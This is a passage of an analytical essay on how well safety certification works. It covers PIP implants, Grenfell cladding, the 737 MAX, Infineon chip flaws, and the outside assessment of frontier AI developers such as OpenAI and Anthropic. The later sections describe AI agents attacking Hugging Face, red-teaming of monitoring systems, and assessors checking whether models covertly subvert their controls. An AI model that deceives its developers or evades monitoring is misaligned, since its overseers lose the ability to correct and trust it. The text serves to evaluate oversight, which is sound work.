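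A smaller amount of the insulation was Kingspan's Kooltherm K15. SMART's *Kingspan and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (2021), a trade union's campaign report based on the Inquiry's evidence, says that Kingspan introduced a more flammable version in 2006 but kept using a 2005 test of the old version in its marketing until October 2020.

Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* reports that the Inquiry blamed manufacturers for "systematic dishonesty". The Inquiry also criticised the bodies that tested and certified the products. It found that the BBA had been incompetent and too keen to accommodate its customers, and that the national accreditation body, which checked assessors such as the BBA, had relied too much on their candour. An accredited certifier had approved the panels, and the accreditation process had not revealed how weak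 the certifier's work was.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres high, which removed much of the need to judge test results for such walls. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a new regulator that must approve the design of high-rise residential buildings before construction starts. The Inquiry recommended going further, by requiring manufacturers to give a single construction regulator the full test history of a product and requiring every certificate to include all the test results behind it. In its 2025 response, the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but decided that the regulator should not itself certify products, because it would then be overseeing its own work.

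Publishing the full test history would help with AI too. A developer that runs a dangerous-capability test five ways and reports only the most reassuring result misleads readers as Arconic misled the BBA. The warning about whole walls also applies when a customer builds a product with filters and tools that the developer's test did not include. If the developer later learns that it underestimated the model's danger, somebody has to tell everyone who relied on the earlier result, which nobody did for the team refurbishing Grenfell.

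### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, approved the design of the 737 MAX in March 2017, certifying that it met the airworthiness requirements, including the limits on dangerous failures. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

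Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. The original design worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing's engineers classed an unwanted activation as "major", a moderate category on the FAA's scale, because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The FAA allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. The moderate rating also allowed Boeing to make MCAS depend on a single sensor of the kind that failed.

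During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It let each activation move the tail up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit, and no longer required a second kind of signal. The tail could move less than 5 degrees in that direction, so two activations could take it to the end of its range. Boeing reviewed the change and kept the "major" rating, but it had not simulated what pilots would face if the sensor failed, including several other alarms at the same time.

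The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing never sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA had delegated most of the approval work, including the work on MCAS, to Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. Such delegation is common in aviation because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the regulator could not hire enough people to replace them. But in a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported possible undue pressure.

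MCAS met its specification, so more testing against that specification would not have found the fault. The hazard analysis behind the specification was wrong, and the people who might have challenged it were working from an outdated description of the system.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event, and the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, protects those employees from interference, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. These measures mostly concern design. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, which design approval could not have prevented.

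AI developers routinely make changes like the one to MCAS. A company may assess a model that can only answer questions, then let it browse the web, run code and work unsupervised for hours. Each step may look small to the team that makes it. A hazard analysis should therefore record what it assumed about the model's capabilities and about the people expected to catch its mistakes, so that anyone who changes either knows to reopen the analysis. Which changes require a new outside assessment is partly a legal question. Outside assessors who depend on the developer to tell them about changes may not learn of important ones, as happened to the FAA's engineers.

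### Infineon's security chips

Passports, bank cards and computers contain small chips that store secret keys and are meant to protect them even from a thief who has the device. Under a scheme called Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory attacks the chip and a public body certifies the result. The scheme grades resistance to attack from 1 to 5. A level 5 certificate means that, within the scope of the evaluation, skilled testers found no weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit.

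*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) shows how to extract a secret key from chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers, using the example of a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. To sign a message, the chip picks a new random number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent secret key. Part of the signing calculation varied slightly in duration with this number, and Roche could measure the differences in the chip's electromagnetic signal with a probe placed close to it. Infineon had disguised the number by multiplying it by another random one, but the second number had only 32 bits, or about 4 billion possible values, so a computer could try them all.

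An attacker needs a few minutes with the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche stresses that using an affected YubiKey is still safer than not using one, because the device's main purpose is to stop phishing. The certificate, however, covered attackers who have the device.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years. In his *EUCLEAK* slides, Roche (2025) counts 77 certification reports for four families of Infineon chips (41, 19, 16 and 1). If these had been 77 independent searches, their failure to find the flaw would put a 95% upper bound of about 3.8% on each search's chance of finding it. If each had had even a 10% chance, all 77 would have missed it only about once in 3,300 times.

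But the evaluations were almost certainly not independent. The chips shared a cryptographic library, the laboratories used similar methods, and each new evaluation of a product commonly builds on the previous one. As far as Roche knows, nobody had previously shown that this version of the algorithm could leak secrets in this way, though researchers had attacked a related version. If the field didn't know of a technique, none of the laboratories would have known to test for it, so the 77 reports may represent only a few independent searches.

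The German Federal Office for Information Security, which had certified many of the chips, issued new certificates after Infineon updated its software. heise online's *EUCLEAK* names three of these certificates, for chips that protect computers. Some affected products in use can be updated, but owners of the others have to manage the risk. By March 2025, Roche had listed corrected libraries for every chip family except the oldest, which includes the chip in the YubiKey he attacked. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not affected.

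Security chips should be easy to test this way because their makers keep them simple so that there is less to attack. A frontier model is far more complex. Testers can try many more attacks on it, and much faster, but they can all miss the same weakness. If five teams try the same published jailbreaks on a model and all fail, a developer should not count this as five independent reasons for confidence. It would learn more by giving one team access to the model's internals and another a long time to invent new methods. When somebody finds a new method, every earlier claim that testers could not break a model of that kind needs checking again, including claims about models that have not changed.

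### What five failures can and cannot establish

In all five cases, somebody other than the certifier brought the failure to light.

| Case | Problem present since | Came to light | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | October 2002 | March 2010 | An inspection by the French health authority |
| Volkswagen (US cars) | 2009 models | 2014–2015 | Road tests by a university |
| Grenfell's panels | January 2008, when the BBA issued the certificate | June 2017 | The fire |
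| 737 MAX | March 2017, when the FAA approved the design | October 2018 | The first crash |
| Infineon | About 2010 | September 2024 | An independent researcher |

These cases include only products that failed after certification, so they leave out the faults that certifiers caught. When a laboratory finds a dangerous fault before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer fixes it or drops the product, and no judge or inquiry writes about it. The cases also leave out failures that nobody has discovered. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, and a more careful company might have kept a similar one going for longer. Omitting the caught faults makes certification look worse than it is, while omitting the undiscovered failures makes it look better, and the cases don't show which effect is larger.

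These case reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The European Commission cites an estimate of 2 million different kinds of medical device on the world market, and PIP's implants were one of them. Infineon's 77 reports come closer to a proper count, but they show how often evaluators missed one flaw and leave out the flaws that evaluators found and had corrected.

Hindsight also affects the details. The missing gel purchases look obvious now that PIP's conduct is known, yet the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in TÜV Rheinland's work in 2015, before reaching the opposite conclusion in 2021. Case reports are also weak evidence that a reform works. Unannounced visits would probably have caught PIP, but a manufacturer that expects them may find a better way to hide its gel.

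A single case can disprove a general assurance. The Volkswagen case showed that a car can pass emissions tests in the laboratory and still exceed the limits on the road. The cases are therefore most useful to AI assessors as a list of specific things to check, such as whether the model on sale is the one that was tested and whether anyone has expanded what it can do since the hazard analysis. To find out how much certification usually reduces risk, researchers also have to count the certified products that caused no trouble and compare certified products with similar uncertified ones.

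## Observational studies: whether certified products and firms are safer

Certifying some products at random would be the most reliable way to measure the effect of certification, much as the Gujarat experiment randomly assigned plants to different audit systems. Because governments rarely allow this, researchers usually compare the harm from products or firms that already differ in who approved them, or whether anyone did. These groups nearly always differ in other ways too, so much of the work is ruling out other explanations for any difference in harm.

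### Boiler inspection

The first federal safety regulation in the United States concerned steamboat boilers. Congress passed a weak law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people. A stronger law, which tightened boiler inspections and required licences for engineers, took effect in January 1853. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, examined whether these laws made travel safer on the Mississippi and its tributaries. They needed figures for travel as well as for explosions, because travel by passengers and crew grew from 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 2.8 billion in 1860. Economists estimated such figures only in the 1970s.

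| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1832 | 43 | 303 |
| 1833–1842 | 18 | 192 |
| 1843–1852 | 9 | 89 |
| 1853–1860 (1852 law in force) | 2.3 | 28 |

These are averages of the yearly rates. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a man who had campaigned for the 1852 law boasted that no passenger had died on these rivers in the roughly seven months since it took effect. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to about 5 in 1853, and deaths fell from 238 to about 10. But 1852 had been an unusually bad year, and in 1854 ten explosions killed 114 people.

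A longer comparison is more convincing. Explosions fell from 103 in the eight years before the law took effect to 47 in the eight years after, although travel grew by 72%. The explosion rate had already been falling by half or more each decade before 1853. If it had only halved again, it would have been about 4.5 per billion person-miles. The actual rate was 2.3, about half that.

Other changes around the time of the law may also have made boilers safer. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where the boiler's pump stopped with the engine and the water could run low. By 1852 many boats had a separate pump that kept running. Boilermakers had also switched from cast to wrought iron for boiler ends, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode. Langlois and colleagues accept that the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect, but suggest that federal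 research may have done more for safety than federal rules. The effects of research and rules are hard to separate, since the law also made boats fit steam gauges sooner than they otherwise would have.

The best-known rules for boilers on land are the design code of ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. ASME published its first code in 1915, ten years after a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding but gives no figures. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 explosions in 1880, while ACHR News, a trade publication, reports 127 deaths from boiler and pressure-vessel accidents over ten years around the end of the twentieth century. Boilers have almost certainly become much safer, but metals, welding and automatic controls also improved over the same period.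 The counts also use different definitions. The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, recorded 2,087 "incidents" in North America in 1996, many of which would not have counted as explosions in 1880.

Researchers could compare states that adopted the code early with states that adopted it late, but states don't adopt safety laws at random, and this can change the result. For example, studies had found that compulsory vehicle inspections cut road deaths by 5% to 15%. In *Non-random assignment, vehicle safety inspection laws and highway fatalities*, Leigh got similar results with the same method, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once he modelled how lobbying groups influenced which states passed inspection laws.

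### Medical devices approved first in Europe or America

Researchers can compare the European and US systems for approving medical devices, which have operated at the same time. Under the older European rules, a notified body could approve a high-risk device on fairly limited evidence that it worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA was supposed to require clinical trials for the riskiest devices.

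*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European approval between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjustment for device type, company size and several other factors, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.4 to 6.2), partly because only 11 of the US-first devices had an alert or recall.

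All 309 devices had European approval, so the comparison is between a stricter and a looser system, not between certified and uncertified products. The Europe-first group includes 103 devices that never received American approval, and the FDA may have kept some of these out. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) describes an earlier study of seven devices that the FDA rejected, five of which had European approval. But the FDA's reasons included badly designed trials and missing data, which do not prove that a device was dangerous.

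The main confounder is that manufacturers choose where to launch. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that devices going through the FDA's strictest process reached the American market a median of 36 months after the European one. A company with a novel, unproven design therefore had good reason to start in Europe. According to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), Hwang and colleagues linked the extra risk to devices that companies introduced earlier in their development. Looser rules allow such early launches, which is one way they could cause harm. But some of these designs would have been riskier than average under any regulator.

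Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. One recall may affect a handful of devices and another millions, and *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* notes that recalls probably understate complications. An industry-funded study that Kramer and colleagues reviewed found about as many high-risk recalls in Europe as in the United States between 2005 and 2009, even though Europe approved more devices. This could mean that European devices were safer, or that European regulators looked less hard for faults and so found fewer. European data were also scarce. When other researchers asked manufacturers for the evidence behind recalled devices, only 2% provided any.

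### Self-declared electrical goods

Hair dryers, irons, kettles and similar goods carry a self-declared CE marking. Some manufacturers also pay for a third-party certification mark, so a survey could compare the safety of products with and without that mark.

In the best-known recent survey, the TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, had its members buy 120 electrical products in 2022 and sent them to independent laboratories. Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023), written by a company official who bought 20 of the products in Stockholm, reports that 85 of the 120 failed. Of these, 28 had faults that could injure someone or damage property. According to the testing company Nemko, every product had a CE marking and no other certification mark. The survey is therefore evidence that self-declaration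 often fails, but it can't show whether third-party certification works better.

The testing industry, which sells the alternative to self-declaration, ran the survey. The results may still be right, and Nemko also cites a 2017 European Commission analysis in which 58% of electronics didn't meet legal requirements. The trend is less certain. The share of dangerous products rose from 17% in 2017 to 23%, but the second figure alone has a sampling uncertainty of about 4 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance.

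A fairer survey would compare marked and unmarked products of the same kind, bought at similar prices from the same shops, with the marks hidden from the laboratory. Even then, manufacturers that pay for a voluntary mark may already be more careful than those that don't.

### Safety-management certificates and injuries

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tried to separate the effect of certification from the tendency of careful firms to seek it. They studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that requires certain processes and procedures but sets no maximum injury rate. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

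Suppose an average workplace has 10 injuries a year, while workplaces about to seek certification have 8, and 6 after they are certified. Comparing certified workplaces with the average would suggest that certification prevents 40% of injuries, but half of that gap existed beforehand. The researchers therefore match each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one. If the uncertified workplaces also start at 8 injuries and fall to 7.5, the estimated effect of certification is only the difference between 7.5 and 6, a 20% reduction. Statisticians call this method matching combined with difference-in-differences.

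Viswanathan and colleagues found a 20% reduction in injuries and illnesses, and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. They also found that certified workplaces had fewer cases than comparable ones even before certification. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), a certifier's account of an earlier version of the study, reports that each additional injury or illness went with a 21% lower chance that a workplace would seek certification in the next two years.

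Both effects help a buyer choose a supplier, because the certificate indicates a safer workplace whatever the reason. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory can count on only the 20%, and perhaps less, since reluctant firms may do little more than the paperwork.

Matching can't rule out every other explanation. A new manager who takes safety seriously might seek certification and also buy better machinery, and the study would then attribute the machinery's safety benefits to certification. An association of certification bodies supplied the data. BSI, which sells such certificates, says the research "conclusively" proves the benefit, which is too strong a claim for a study of roughly 300 certified workplaces without random assignment.

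Other studies differ on the size of the effect. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found significantly better safety after certification at 211 American manufacturers. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted the general quality standard ISO 9001. The adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

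The study with the largest sample gives the weakest support for the claim that certified firms are safer. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 were certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
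| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms did worse on fatal accidents, and this was the only statistically significant difference. After adjustment for sector and size, certified firms had somewhat fewer minor accidents, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms. Certification was also more common in dangerous sectors. About 45% of construction firms had a certificate, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. This is compatible with the American result, because firms in dangerous industries may face more pressure to get certified, while the safer firms within each industry may be the ones that do.

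The survey covered a single period, so it can't show whether accidents fell after certification. It also relied largely on interviews with managers, and the share of firms certified, 37%, seems high for a sample in which more than a quarter had fewer than ten employees. The figure for deaths is especially unreliable, even with 5,000 firms surveyed, because deaths are rare and the figure averages each firm's own rate. One death in a firm of five people counts as 200 per 1,000, so six such deaths would produce the entire average for certified firms.

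### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices allow a similar study, although they are much narrower than frontier AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

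Recalls affected 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing. The gap shrank after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as whether a device combined software with hardware. Those devices had far more recalls than software alone. After adjustment, devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

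Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much, because they included reports of faults after release. If poor testing lets a fault through, and users report it before the manufacturer recalls the device, adjusting for those reports hides part of the harm that poor testing caused. The statistical model also pulls uncertain effects towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalls but makes a modest effect harder to see.

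### What frontier AI lacks

All these studies needed many similar units, somebody to record the harm, and requirements that stayed the same long enough for the harm to appear. Steamboats had 150 explosions in 16 years, American workplaces reported their injuries to a government agency, and OHSAS 18001 remained in use for nearly two decades.

There are only a few frontier models at a time, and there is no established safety certificate for comparing them. Suppose 10 of 20 models had one, and five of the uncertified models had a serious incident but only one of the certified models did. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time even if certification made no difference. The models would also come from a handful of companies, so the comparison might show only that one company was more careful than another.

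A certified model provides only one case for judging whether certification works, however many conversations it has. From a hundred million conversations, researchers can measure very precisely how often the model gives dangerous medical advice, but the same model produced all the answers, and whoever certified it made one decision. Steamboat inspectors, by contrast, examined each boat's boilers, so each boat provided a separate case.

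Timing is also a problem for observational studies of frontier AI. Half of the recalls of AI medical devices came more than 15 months after authorisation, and a developer may replace a frontier model within that time. Tests and safeguards also change quickly, so a study of last year's assessments may not apply to this year's.

### What incident data could support

Incident reports could support better studies of the companies that build products on frontier models. There are many such companies, and some use the same model. If some are certified for how they manage AI, for example to the standard ISO/IEC 42001, researchers could use the design of Viswanathan and colleagues to compare their data leaks or harmful errors with those of similar companies before and after certification. A good result would show that certified companies use the model more safely, but not that the model itself is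 safe.

Developers could also measure the effect of a safeguard by introducing it for some users before others. This would work for harms that are common and easy to recognise, but developers would learn little about a harm that happens once in several years or that nobody notices.

Either kind of study would need a fixed definition of an incident and a record of how much people used each system. Without usage figures, a popular model would look dangerous because more use produces more incidents. Certified and uncertified companies would also have to report incidents equally thoroughly, because a certified company that monitors its systems closely may report more incidents than a careless competitor. If a regulator required certificates only for the most dangerous systems, that would also bias the comparison. Spanish industry had a similar bias, because certificates were most common in the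 most dangerous sectors.

The hardest claims to study concern catastrophes that have not happened, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. If neither certified nor uncertified models have caused one, there is no difference to measure. Even if a hundred comparable and independent models had caused none, the 3/n upper bound on the risk would be about 3% per model, and newer models may be more dangerous than those hundred.

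Researchers can study warning signs instead, such as successful jailbreaks or agents that exceed their permissions. Steamboat crews had seen enough explosions to know that they tended to follow low water, even though the crews did not understand why. Nobody has seen enough AI catastrophes to know which minor incidents come before them. Among the Spanish firms, the certified ones had fewer minor accidents but more deaths. A sudden rise in minor AI incidents would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but a fall would not establish that a catastrophe had become less likely.

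## Outside assessments of frontier AI companies in practice

Accident figures can't yet show which AI companies are careful, so anyone checking a company's safety claims depends on assessors who have looked inside it. Until recently, most outside assessors tested a model briefly around its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing some assessors into their offices. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent outside assessment. Public alarm had also grown since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

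Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such assessors should see or how they should report. Each company therefore negotiates who chooses the question, what the assessor may see and who can remove material from the report. An outsider needs to know these terms to judge how far to trust a favourable conclusion.

### METR at Anthropic

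METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, evaluates frontier models. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the assessors may also work for other companies. Anthropic will still generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

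METR may publish its views on the level of risk, on incidents and on Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom than METR, which is in the top of three planned tiers. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what assessors could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

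Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal power over the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's access covers the company rather than one model, so the team can revise its conclusions when a new model finishes training, but readers of its published reports will not learn of any change until the next report appears.

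METR's earlier work suggests that it is willing to criticise the companies it assesses. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updates* also describes two exercises in which assessors spent three weeks attacking a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found new, specific vulnerabilities for the company to fix, but they don't show how many remain.

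### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September too. The company's previous inside investigation had been brief. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

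OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from the assessors' own announcements and from passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Question | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
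| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, earlier transcripts |
| Goodfire | What is going wrong inside models as they train? | Model internals |

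OpenAI defined much of the subject matter. In September it had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives companies time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Computer security researchers accept similar delays because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's safety tests are weak, because customers may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

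Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls:

- training did not encourage subversion
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- reasoning behind it would be detectable

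The third claim concerns past events, so Apollo could verify it, in ISO/IEC's terms, if the records are complete. The fourth is partly a prediction, so Apollo could at most find it plausible. None of the claims includes a failure rate or a level of confidence, so Apollo will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. If OpenAI redacts evidence behind a conclusion, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects the conclusion.

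Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually specific terms for the pilot, which lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI also approves each team member. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

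Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one. The board committee will get the full report. If OpenAI's tests work well on released models but badly on a more capable internal one, the public may therefore learn only about the released models.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Its findings will describe that run and become less relevant when OpenAI trains the next model. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

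As Mowshowitz points out, Goodfire's work is closer to contract research because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. ISO/IEC categorizes assessments by who controls the work, so much of Goodfire's work could count as first-party assessment. It may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it should add little to an outsider's confidence.

Several AI safety researchers said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over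 time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, so the critics seem to be right about the promise. The access is still much deeper than outsiders usually get, and Transluce and Apollo can publish the restrictions they work under, so readers can take them into account.

### Talking to employees, and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can tell an assessor about a problem that no document mentions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak with, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

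There is a reasonable case for the confirmation rule, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But the approval rule prevents employees outside the approved group from raising concerns with Apollo in confidence. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

The issue was sensitive because OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in October, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.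 He said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

These accounts don't let an outsider decide whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with assessors. The three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Clear written permission to talk would protect employees. A list of approved names gives some of that protection, but the company can also use it to see who is likely to have talked. Korbak later wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors really get employee-level access and are not just hired for a specific job.

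### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed), the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models, has a narrower task than the embedded assessors. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release and do related research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps evaluators elicit capabilities that refusals could otherwise hide. Because the results describe what the model can do, the government would need separate tests to learn how well the safeguards work.

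CAISI's main concern is national security, and its priorities can change with the government. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and that by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Officials can use such evaluations without anyone publishing them, so outsiders may not be able to check all the results. The agreements cover evaluation and research, not approval. A result goes out of date when the developer changes the model, which is presumably one reason for also testing models after release.

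### A worked case: research acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a separate project that began before the embedded team's work. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared tests or safeguards for them.

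METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

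The estimate draws on a benchmark index, Anthropic's version of one designed by the research group Epoch AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is justifiably wider, because the interval covers only uncertainty in the index's growth. METR was also concerned that the index may exaggerate general improvement, since it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

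METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If the contributions simply add together, a pace that rose from 1 to 2 would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. Researchers still did most of the work with AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

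Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR could easily have published the more dramatic number, so its caution adds some credibility to its judgement on the evidence that outsiders can't see.

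There is a lot of such evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has under the October arrangement, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's explanation that it could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and that a table lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An outsider's position on the main findings is roughly this:

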